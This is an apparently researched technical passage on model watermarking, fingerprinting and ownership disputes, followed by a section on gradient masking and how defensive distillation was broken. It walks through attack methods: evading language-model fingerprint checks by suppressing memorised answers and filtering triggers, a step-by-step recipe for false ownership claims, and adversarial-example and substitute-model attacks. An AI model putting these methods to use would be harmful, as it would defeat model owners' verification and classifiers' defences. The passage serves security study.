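A trigger set has a different weakness, because the thief may control everything that passes between the verifier and the model. Nasery and colleagues studied this situation for language models in September 2025. In their threat model, a dishonest host has the marked weights and sells access to the model, while the owner can only send it questions. The host knows how the marking method works but not the random choices used to create the owner's mark. The host also has no other model of equal quality, since otherwise it would have no reason to steal this one.

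The researchers attacked ten schemes on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They counted an attack as successful on a question if the reply no longer passed the owner's test. To measure usefulness, they compared the model's average score before and after the attack on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, maths, graduate-level science and trivia.

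The first weakness is that six of the schemes train or edit a model to repeat a fixed answer. The host can disrupt that answer by making the model avoid its most likely wording at the start of a reply, and a slightly different reply is usually good enough for ordinary customers. Instructional Fingerprinting was especially easy to disturb because its training also teaches the model to reply "I am sorry, this is a random message" to inputs that merely resemble a trigger. When the host blocks the first word of the secret answer, the next most likely word is often "I", and the model continues with the apology.

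Interfering with every reply makes the service worse, especially for questions with short factual answers. The host can instead interfere only when the probability of the next word is suspiciously high, because a model gives unusually high probability to an answer it has memorised. Training the mark less thoroughly would lower this probability, but fine-tuning would then remove the mark more easily.

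The third weakness is that triggers found by search contain gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch. In a test of RoFL, a scheme designed to survive fine-tuning, a small, free model distinguished the owner's questions from real users' questions almost perfectly.

The last weakness affects marks that bias the choice of words across a whole subject, such as health. The bias should appear only in that subject, but it also appeared in about 35% of texts generated from unrelated openings. The host can therefore learn the favoured words from ordinary text and suppress them, much as in the neutralisation attack of Pan and colleagues.

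The table gives each scheme's overall success rate, followed by the result when the verifier accepted a looser match. FPEdit plants short phrases by editing a few weights, EditMF does the same with invented facts about novels, and ImF uses longer, natural-sounding answers. MergePrint is meant to survive merging with other models.

| Scheme | Owner's questions that failed | With looser matching | Usefulness lost |
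|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| ImF | 100% | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | Almost none |
| ProFLingo | 100% | No separate test | Almost none |
| RoFL | 100% | No separate test | Almost none |
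| MergePrint | 100% | No separate test | Almost none |
| Domain-specific watermark | 65% | No separate test | About 8% |

The overall figures are 100% for eight schemes, 94% for one and 65% for one, but they don't mean the owner would lose every dispute. In the Chain & Hash test with 128 questions, a failure rate of 95% leaves about six correct answers. If an unmarked model would give each secret word once in 1,000 tries, six or more matches would happen by luck less than once in 100 million tests. An owner who asks enough questions could therefore still have a strong case, though asking more won't help where all the questions fail.

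The test conditions may also have favoured the host. The researchers interfered with fewer than 16 tokens at the start of a reply, and usually let the model write no more than 24. A longer reply might contain the secret answer further on, though a host could extend the interference with some loss of quality. The experiments covered chat models but not models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

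Nasery and colleagues recommend questions that look like those ordinary users ask, and answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities. Verification shouldn't depend on exact repetition. The marks should be independent, so that finding one doesn't help a thief find the others. Nobody should be able to discover them by prompting the model.

EditMF gives some support to the advice about exact repetition, because a model's owner can ask about the same invented fact in several ways. On Llama, the verifier still recovered about 30% of the facts when it tried four wordings of each question. *SEW* instead uses an exact trigger that a thief can't easily reconstruct, but it was tested on image classifiers, so the results are little evidence of how it would fare against a host who filters a language model's questions and answers. An owner worried about both reconstruction and filtering may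 have to compromise between a narrow trigger and a broad one.

### Marks with a guarantee

The results above cover only the attacks that researchers tried. A certified watermark comes with a proof that it will survive any change to the weights up to a stated size, whatever attack produces the change.

The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. If a thief changes one weight by 0.6 and another by 0.8, the distance is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.

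Bansal and colleagues get their guarantee from randomised smoothing, a technique that researchers first developed to protect classifiers against adversarial examples. The verifier makes thousands of copies of the suspect model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and counts how many triggers work in every copy. The median of these counts is the model's score. Because the score averages over a whole region of possible weights, a small move by the thief can't change it abruptly. In symbols,

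h₅₀(θ + δ) ≥ h_q(θ), where q = Φ(−ε/σ)

Here θ is the original weights, and δ is the thief's change to them, whose size is less than ε. The noise has standard deviation σ, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. h₅₀ is the median score of the noisy copies, and h_q is the score that a share q of them fall below.

With σ = 1 and ε = 1, q is 15.9%. The bell curve guarantees that a result seen in 15.9% of the owner's noisy copies will appear in at most 50% of the thief's. The owner can therefore make 10,000 noisy copies of the original, rank them from worst to best, and look at the one about 1,590 places from the bottom. The thief's median can't be lower than that copy's score. (The actual calculation is slightly more cautious because 10,000 copies are only a sample.)

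For a CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 51% of the triggers were guaranteed to still work after any change up to a distance of 1. At a distance of 1.2, the guarantee fell to 5%. To make the mark this stable, the owner also had to add noise during training, which doubled the computing time and lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

Ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's weights well beyond this distance. In the first pass through the data, it moved the CIFAR-10 model's weights by 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.93 at a rate of 0.001. At the lower rate, a thief would move the weights out of the guaranteed region after about a third of one pass.

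The mark often survives well beyond what the proof guarantees. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at either rate, all the CIFAR-10 triggers still worked in the test with noisy copies. But the verifier needs access to the weights to add the noise. With plain queries to the model fine-tuned at the lower rate, only 9.4% of the triggers worked, no better than guessing among ten classes. No triggers worked even in the noisy test after a harsher attack, which retrained the model on its own answers with regularisation, an extra penalty that can push the weights far from their old values.

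In *IPCert*, Jiang, Fang and Gong extend the guarantee by holding a separate vote on each trigger. All the noisy copies classify the picture, and the most common answer counts, so one copy that gets many triggers wrong matters less. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed that every trigger would still work after any change of up to 1.25. The higher guarantee didn't increase false matches. None of 50 independently trained models matched more than 15% of the triggers.

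An increase from 1 to 1.25 looks small next to fine-tuning distances of nearly 20, but it would be just as misleading to call fine-tuning sixteen times as strong. The direction of a change matters more than its length. The IPCert experiments compared a targeted attack with ordinary fine-tuning on classifiers carrying the mark of Adi and colleagues:

| Change to the CIFAR-10 model | Distance | Triggers that still worked |
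|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 2 | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning for 50 passes | 15.76 | 61% |
| Retraining on the model's own answers for 50 passes | 15.08 | 80% |

The targeted attack kept the model accurate while moving the weights about an eighth as far as fine-tuning did. In this test, an insider had given the thief the secret pictures, so the result shows the worst case rather than what a typical thief could do. Still, it shows that a small change to the weights can be enough to erase an ordinary mark.

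Guaranteeing a much larger distance may not be possible. Bansal and colleagues found that a deliberately harmful change of only 1.8 in the weights could reduce a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 8.4%, which is worse than guessing. A guarantee at that distance would have to cover models that no longer work. Fine-tuning, however, can move the weights ten times as far and leave the model usable.

Distance is also a poor measure of a thief's effort. Reordering the units in a layer takes a few seconds and can move the weights a long way, but every trigger will still work. Yan and colleagues add extra neurons, which gives the two models different numbers of weights, so the distance between them can't be measured.

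## From a detected mark to a proof of ownership

Even if a mark survives every change the thief makes to the model, and the owner's test finds it in the suspect model, the accused developer can still say that the match is a coincidence or that the owner rigged the test. A judge has to rule out both before treating the result as proof, and then find out who had the model first and whether the other party had permission to use it.

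### The odds of a coincidence

Take a trigger set of 100 pictures, each with a label that the owner drew at random from ten classes. Whatever an innocent model answers for a picture, there is a one in ten chance that the owner happened to draw the same label, so the model should match about 10 of the 100. Suppose the suspect matches 30. The chance of an innocent model matching at least that many is

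P = Σₖ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

where k runs from 30 to 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick which k triggers match. That is about one in 41 million. Even a copy that fails 70 of the triggers therefore gives strong evidence, and an owner who tested 100,000 innocent models would have only a 0.24% chance of finding one that did this well.

The calculation works because the labels are random. It fails when the owner gives every trigger the same label, as in the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues. If an independently trained classifier associates the small white square with the digit 7, it may give the owner's label to every trigger, and 100 matches are then hardly better evidence than one.

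It also fails when the owner searches for suitable inputs instead of drawing labels at random. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often independently trained classifiers matched honestly made trigger sets. On CIFAR-10, the highest rate for the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues was the 10% expected from random labels. For a fingerprint made of adversarial examples, the highest rate was 28%. At that rate, an innocent model would match 30 or more of 100 triggers about 36% of the time.

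Running the test on innocent models is a useful check, but, as with comparisons of weights, a few dozen clean results can't establish odds of one in millions. Even a sound figure is only the chance that an innocent model would test positive, which is different from the chance that this suspect model is innocent. The judge also has to consider why the owner tested this model and whether its developer could have obtained the original.

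### Triggers that fool every model

All of this assumes an honest owner. Liu and colleagues studied a dishonest one, who makes a false claim over a model that someone else trained independently. The claimant proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model for some common task, and several more models independently of it.
2. Take ordinary pictures and change each one slightly until these models get it wrong.
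3. Register the pictures and the wrong labels as a trigger set, with a date, and wait for someone else to release a model for the same task.

The attack works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning an image that fools several models will often fool another. So the claimant doesn't need to see the victim's model, which may not exist yet.

Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 triggers on several published schemes. They considered different ways for a judge to set the pass mark. A strict judge makes copies of a marked model and uses the lowest score among them. A moderate judge averages the scores of copied and independent models. The table shows the hardest CIFAR-10 test, in which the claimant and the victim used different architectures and training photos.

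| Scheme | Triggers the innocent model matched | Moderate pass mark | Strict pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues (abstract pictures) | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Jia and colleagues (entangled triggers) | 69.3% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| Blind watermark (triggers that look like ordinary pictures) | 94.3% | 61.5% | 100% |
| DAWN (wrong answers to a few queries) | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| Fingerprint made of adversarial examples | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87.0% |

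A moderate judge would have accepted all five false claims, and a strict one would have accepted three. By Liu and colleagues' figures, both the blind watermark and DAWN resisted false claims under the strict rule in this test, though they write that only the blind watermark did. DAWN failed when the two models shared an architecture or training data.

They also attacked dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. Even when nobody cheats, the test can fail. Independent models trained on similar photos scored up to 90%, above both of its thresholds.

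False claims of ownership take little computing time. For CIFAR-10, the claimant needed ten extra models at 18 minutes each and about 14 minutes to alter the pictures, a little over three hours in total on one processor. A claimant whose own model had only 75% accuracy could still pass every moderate threshold against a victim's model with 86.3%.

The researchers then tried Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces. They knew neither its architecture nor its training data, yet it gave the registered wrong answer to about 68% of their pictures, enough to pass even the strict threshold for all five schemes in the table. This test had only two possible labels, so any mistake counted as a match, which made it easier to pass than a test with ten. The attack also assumes that the claimant has data much like the victim's, which is realistic for faces and common objects but less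 so for a company's private medical scans.

### Why an early date doesn't help

A dated commitment exposes someone who invents triggers after seeing a model, because their date comes too late. But a false claimant can register triggers before the victim's model exists, so the date on the claim is both genuine and earlier than the model.

Dates are still worth requiring, because without them a false claimant can query the finished model and tailor the pictures to it, which is much easier. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamped commitment.

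One remedy is for the judge to run the triggers on independently trained models and reject the claim if those models pass too. This would catch the attack described above, but a claimant who can query the judge's models may be able to find triggers that work on the suspect model but not on the judge's. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many claims each accuser can bring, or charging for them. The remedy is also hard to apply to large language models. No judge can afford to train several from scratch, so the judge would have to borrow other developers' models and make sure that none is related to the suspect model.

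It is safer for the judge to choose the triggers. For a mark like that of Adi and colleagues, the judge would pick the pictures and labels at random and give them to the owner, who would train the model on them before release. The one-in-41-million figure would then hold, because the claimant had no influence over the labels. The drawback is that every owner must involve a judge in every release, although few will have a dispute. For a fingerprint, the judge can wait until there is a dispute and then generate the inputs from the registered model. This remedy doesn't work for DAWN, because its triggers come from customers' queries.

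A cryptographic proof that the owner followed the official procedure doesn't work for watermarks, because the owner picks the pictures before the part of the procedure that the proof can cover. For fingerprints, the proof would have to cover the model's training, and Liu and colleagues think this would take far too much computation.

Developers could also make their models harder to fool through adversarial training, which means training them on adversarial examples. When Liu and colleagues did this, the innocent CIFAR-10 model matched 32.5% of the false triggers instead of 94.3%. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long. The false claim would still have succeeded under the scheme of Adi and colleagues, which has a moderate pass mark of 29%, although Liu and colleagues describe the defence as effective.

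### Registering a target in advance

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to make false ownership claims harder. Some fingerprints compare two models' outputs on chosen pictures and treat similar outputs as a sign of copying. A false claimant can exploit this by choosing unusually easy pictures, which every good model classifies correctly and with great confidence. In ModelDiff, one such test, easy pictures reduced the average distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093 on one set of dog photos. The average for real copies was 0.108, so the unrelated models looked more closely related than the copies.

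With FIT-Print, the owner must register a specific target, such as a small logo of 256 black or white squares, together with the model and the test pictures. In one version of the method, each square has its own test picture. The owner alters this picture slightly so that the model's output for it is either close to or far from its output for the original, depending on the square's colour. The square is read as one colour if the cosine similarity between the two outputs is above 0.924, and as the other if it is below.

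The verifier reads all 256 squares from the suspect's outputs and accepts the claim if no more than 80 are wrong. Guessing would get about 128 wrong, and would get 80 or fewer wrong less than once in a billion attempts.

In the tests, FIT-Print recognised all 48 copies, including pruned models and models trained on the original's outputs. It raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with unrelated models, while five older black-box fingerprints wrongly flagged between 4% and 40% of them. Even so, a method with a false-alarm rate of about 2% could produce 144 clean results, and the uncertainty is larger still because the comparisons reused the same few dozen models.

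Like the earlier calculation, the one-in-a-billion figure assumes random test pictures, but a cheat would choose them. Shao and colleagues also let a cheat tune the pictures on unrelated models, and the error rates on innocent models hardly changed. Their explanation is that adversarial examples aimed at a particular answer transfer less well than those aimed at any wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues' results only partly support that explanation. In their hardest tests, triggers aimed at a particular label did worse on CIFAR-10 (69% against 94%) but better on ten classes from ImageNet (88% against 73%). A pattern of 256 squares is a much stricter target than one label, so FIT-Print is probably harder to cheat than the older methods. But the main evidence comes from small image classifiers and attacks by its inventors, which is not enough to justify their statement that it "perfectly neutralizes"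 false claims.

### Two marks in one model

In an ambiguity attack, a thief claims to own the model they stole. The thief either finds a key that happens to fit the weights or trains a second mark into them. Both the thief and the owner can then show a judge a mark in the same model.

A dated commitment settles this kind of dispute. Before releasing the model, the owner commits to their name, the model, the triggers and the expected answers. The thief can only do the same after getting the model, so the owner's date is earlier. Including the name stops someone else from presenting the commitment as their own.

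Yao and colleagues suggest another test for cases where a thief has added a second mark. Only the owner can produce a version of the model that contains their mark alone, unless the thief has removed the original mark. The test wouldn't expose a thief who has fitted a key to the unchanged weights, because the forged key would also work on the owner's clean copy. In that case, the judge needs either the dates or a scheme in which the key determines the mark.

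A registration date shows who registered a model first, which isn't always the person who trained it. If the owner never registers the model, a thief can register the stolen file and hold the oldest commitment. Two marks can also both be legitimate, for example when a company fine-tunes an open model under its licence and adds its own mark. The dispute is then about the licence terms, which neither mark can resolve.

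### Revealing a secret to prove it

A thief who sees a secret input and its answer in court can train the model to forget them, as with the pictures of Adi and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues point out that the thief can also share the pair with others who hold copies of the model, and that they may work out from it how the owner made the other pairs. Winning one lawsuit could therefore make the next one harder to win.

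iSeal replaces a fixed list of secrets with a secret way of generating them. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters and uses it to set up an encoder, a small network that scrambles text. It also chooses the texts to scramble. The owner trains the language model to turn the scrambled text back into plain text. The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief who steals the weights doesn't get it.

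In a dispute, the judge picks one of the plain texts, scrambles it, sends it to the suspect and compares the reply with the original. The judge uses a different text for each dispute. A thief who has seen one scrambled text and its answer should learn nothing useful about the others. In the researchers' tests, the mark still worked after a thief had trained the model to forget pairs revealed earlier.

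This arrangement also makes false claims harder, since the claimant chooses neither the key nor the texts. But it requires an authority that everyone trusts, and anyone who obtained the encoder could generate unlimited pairs and use them to train the mark away. The proof that a few pairs reveal nothing assumes, for simplicity, that the encoder is linear. Cryptographers avoid purely linear ciphers because someone with enough known pairs can solve for the rest. The tests are therefore better evidence for iSeal than the proof, although they come from iSeal's inventors.

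### What settled real disputes

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that after a customer's employee leaked "miqu", Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. A different watermark for each customer would be a good way to trace such a leak, but the article doesn't mention any test of the mark. Mistral settled the question of ownership by acknowledging the model as its own, which nobody contested. On the page where the files appeared, Mensch commented only that the poster "might consider attribution".

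A few months later, the developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had to make a case against Llama3-V without a deliberate watermark. They set out their evidence in a Hugging Face discussion, *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*. Llama3-V ran on their own code and configuration file after they renamed some of its parameters. It could also read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips, a skill they had trained into their model using scans they had not published.

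They tested several models built on Llama 3 with about 1,000 of these scans. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave exactly the same answer for 87% of them, while no other pair of models agreed on any, so their shared ancestor, Llama 3, couldn't explain the match. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and the two models had 182 mistakes in common. If the mistakes had fallen at random, they would have had about 46 in common. Some overlap is normal because some characters are harder than others, but that doesn't explain why no other pair agreed.

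The private scans worked much like a trigger set, but the developers had made them to teach the model a skill, so it would be hard to argue that they had picked the scans to incriminate Llama3-V. However, the developers had no dated commitment, and outsiders had to take their word that the scans were unpublished.

Two Stanford undergraduates involved in Llama3-V apologised on 3 June 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). In a statement quoted in Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model*, they said that they had mainly helped to promote the model, had not known of the earlier work and had removed Llama3-V. Nasery and colleagues credit black-box fingerprinting with the withdrawal. This slightly overstates the method's role, because the evidence also included matching code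 and configuration, which anyone could inspect.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE shows how much weaker a similarity score is without that kind of support. On 4 July 2025, someone using the name HonestAGI published an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub comparing Huawei's model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese news site TMTPost, reports that the analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control how a model relates words to one another. HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's published code.

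The next day, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Neither the denial nor the deletion shows whether Pangu was built that way.

A correlation of 0.927 is weak evidence that one model was derived from another unless unrelated models usually score much lower. Suppose some property of the weights tends to grow from a model's first layer to its last. If one model has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an unrelated one has 2, 3, 5 and 6, their correlation is 0.99 simply because both rise. The copyright notice is firmer evidence, but it suggests only that Huawei's engineers reused some of Alibaba's code, which they could have done while training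 their own weights. Both models' weights are public, so researchers could run a test with a known false-alarm rate, such as the independence test that works across different architectures. That would be more informative than either the correlation or the notice.

The distillation accusations of February 2026 also relied on account records and patterns in the prompts, and the public evidence in these disputes included no watermark test. Shao and colleagues note that there are still no mature legal provisions for the independent verifier their method depends on, so an owner who brings a watermark match to court would first have to persuade the judge that the procedure is sound and that the person running it is impartial.

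## How gradient masking is meant to stop attacks

Gradient masking is supposed to make adversarial examples hard to find. Watermarks don't protect a model against these attacks. Defensive distillation, the best-known attempt at masking, looked very successful for a few months, and its failure explains most of what researchers now think about masking.

### Following the gradient

The spam filter in the first section had one input. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072, one number between 0 and 1 for each colour of each pixel. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient for all of them at once, move every number slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeat the process from the new image. The standard version of this attack is projected gradient descent:

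xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓE(xₖ))]

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, E is the model's error, ∇ₓE is the gradient with respect to the input, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each number in the image, so every number moves by α. Π is the projection, which pulls back any number that has moved more than the attack budget ε from its original value or left the range 0 to 1.

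For example, if three of the numbers are (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, and the gradient's signs are +, − and +, the first step gives (0.51, 0.19, 0.91). After three steps in the same direction, the numbers are (0.53, 0.17, 0.93). A fourth step would take the first number to 0.54, so the projection puts it back to 0.53. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step because the best direction can change along the way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took between 100 and 10,000 steps when they tested defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They consider the exact choice of optimiser far less important than using a method that takes many steps.

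The gradient is so useful because it shows which way to move each number so that thousands of tiny changes add up. Suppose that raising any one of the 3,072 numbers by a small amount changes the error by 0.01 times that amount, up for some numbers and down for others. An attacker who knows which way to move each number, and moves them all by 0.03, raises the error by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.92. If the attacker guesses the directions instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the error typically changes by only √3,072 × 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.017. Guessing is about 55 times less effective, and the disadvantage grows with the size of the image.

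### The case for small gradients

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) argue in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that, because attacks depend on gradients, a defender should reduce the gradients around ordinary inputs. This would make the model smoother and force an attacker to alter an image more to fool it.

The argument is sound if the model's output changes slowly everywhere within the attack budget. But a gradient describes only how the output changes very close to one input. A defence can reduce the gradient to zero without making the nearest misclassified input any further away, as the example of the spam filter that hid its score showed.

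### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed to shrink the gradients with a variant of distillation in which the developer copies their own model into a second one of the same size. The method relies on a temperature, T, which is a number that divides the model's scores before the model turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Class i has score zᵢ and probability pᵢ. If two classes have scores of 5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, while a temperature of 100 gives them 51.2% and 48.8%.

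The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train a first network in the usual way, but at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, using these probabilities as the correct answers.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The inventors expected the recorded probabilities to help because they show which classes resemble each other, which would make the second network less likely to fit each training image too tightly. The change of temperature turned out to matter more. At a temperature of 100, a network needs a gap of 500 between two scores to be as confident as an ordinary network is with a gap of 5. Training therefore makes the scores about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the developer sets the temperature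 back to 1.

For the usual training error and two classes, the error signal that starts the gradient calculation equals the probability of the wrong class:

error signal = 1 / (1 + e^gap)

The signal is about 0.0067 with a gap of 5 and about 10⁻²¹⁷ with a gap of 500. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records the second signal as zero. To get the gradient for a pixel, the attacker's program multiplies the signal by the rate at which the scores change with the pixel. That rate is also about 100 times higher in the distilled network, but the gradient is still zero because the signal was recorded as zero.

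Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that uses gradients to pick the most useful pixels and changes them by a large amount. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, stopping after 112 changes. At a temperature of 100, the success rate on handwritten digits fell from 95.89% to 0.45%, about four of the 900 attempts. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Distillation lowered accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried.

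They also measured the gradients directly. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother model, but their calculations used 32-bit numbers, so many of these gradients were probably zeros produced by rounding.

Their mathematical argument that a higher temperature reduces the gradient assumed that the scores stay the same, but training at a high temperature makes them larger. The inventors acknowledged that they needed further analysis to explain why the benefit should last after the temperature returned to 1. They were more confident about adaptive attacks, writing that even if an attacker knew about the defence, "it is not clear how he could exploit this".

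### The wrong answers were still there

Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 doesn't change which score is highest, so the model classifies every image, including every adversarial example, as it did before. A distilled network differs somewhat from an ordinary network with larger scores because it was trained a second time, but the comparison explains most of what happened next.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the ten scores in digit classifiers. It averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. They divided the distilled network's scores by 100 before computing the gradient, which in the example above turns the gap of 500 back into 5. With this and two other small changes, the same kind of attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, altering about 36 pixels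 on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time, altering 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

A month later they published three stronger attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner stopped using the training error as the thing to optimise. Their attack looks for a change δ to image x that minimises

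‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, 0)

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, f is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the attacker's target class, t, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker searches for the smallest value that works. Raising the target's score by 1 reduces f by 1 whether the gap is 500 or 5, so large scores no longer prevent the attacker from finding which direction to change the input.

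The new attacks succeeded on every image and for every measure of distance. That alone would prove little, because Carlini and Wagner counted any change that produced the target class as a success, however large it was. The size of the changes is better evidence. These are the averages when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Images | What the attack minimised | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
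|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| Digits | Straight-line distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Digits | Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Number of pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest change to any pixel | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. That is fair for the digit results, where they also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no relationship between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example. It's a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the straight-line distance nearly doubled. But a change of 0.023 is only about six of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the altered photos still look the same to a person. This small increase in distance is also much weaker than the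 near-total protection that the original tests suggested.

Rounding doesn't explain every failed attack. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign attack, which takes a single large step in the direction of the gradient's signs. Carlini and Wagner note that this attack kept failing even after the attacker divided the scores by the temperature, and they couldn't explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that attacks much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's can also get past distillation.

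### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can also avoid the masked gradients altogether by computing them on a different model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this without seeing the target's weights, its training data or even its probabilities. The attacker needs only the label that the target gives to each image:

1. Collect a small set of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
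2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute model on these images and labels.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to alter each image in the direction that changes the substitute's answer fastest, ask the target to label the new images, and train the substitute again on the larger set.
5. After a few rounds, make adversarial examples for the substitute and send them to the target.

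The fourth step places the queries near the boundaries between classes, where they are most informative. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the number of images, so an attacker who starts with 100 has used 800 queries after three rounds. With 800 queries, 96.19% of the adversarial examples fooled a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues had trained and hosted through Amazon's service, and 88.94% fooled one they had trained and hosted through Google's. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, far more than the 0.03 in the example above.

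The attack works because adversarial examples transfer from the substitute to the target. The false ownership claims in the previous section also relied on transfer. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute's gradients were correlated with the target's. The substitute doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as its decision boundaries are roughly the same as the target's.

They then tried the method on digit classifiers distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign attack failed when they computed it on the distilled model but succeeded at every temperature when computed on a substitute. The substitute had learned from the distilled model's labels without high-temperature distillation, so its gradients were normal.

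The same paper introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One of its examples is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. The label stays constant until a different training example becomes the closest, so an attacker has no slope to follow. However, adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier can still fool it.

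Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation through transfer, without querying the distilled classifier. They trained an ordinary digit classifier on half of the training data and a distilled one on the other half. They then made adversarial examples for the ordinary classifier, adjusting each until the target class's score exceeded every other class's by a margin, κ. Nearly all the examples transferred to another ordinary network once κ reached about 20, and to the distilled network once it reached 40. Distillation therefore made the attack somewhat harder here too, but didn't prevent it.

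*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes from these results that attackers can use transferred examples to get around any defence that only interferes with the search and leaves the wrong predictions in place. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) proposes a revised version of that defence. It acknowledges that attackers can evade the original and attributes the success of substitute models to gradient masking.

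### Masking by accident

Adversarial training can unintentionally hide a model's gradients if the training examples come from an attack that takes only one step.

Suppose an image consists of a single brightness value of 0.5 and the attacker may change it by 0.1. A one-step attack jumps to 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the sign of the gradient at 0.5. The model gets 0.6 wrong and 0.4 right, and at first the gradient points to 0.6. Training can lower the error on the attacked image by correcting the answer at 0.6, or by bending the error curve slightly around 0.5 so that the gradient points the other way. In the second case, the attack jumps to 0.4 and the training error falls as it would after a real improvement, even though the model still gets 0.6 wrong.

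Athalye and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with showing that models can learn gradients that point in the wrong direction. Athalye's group reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguishes three kinds, which the next section covers.

Papernot and colleagues had already seen signs of accidental masking in their work on substitutes. They trained digit classifiers on one-step adversarial examples, then attacked them with more one-step examples. The last two columns show how often the attack succeeded.

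| Change allowed in training | Change allowed in the attack | Gradient from the model itself | Gradient from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

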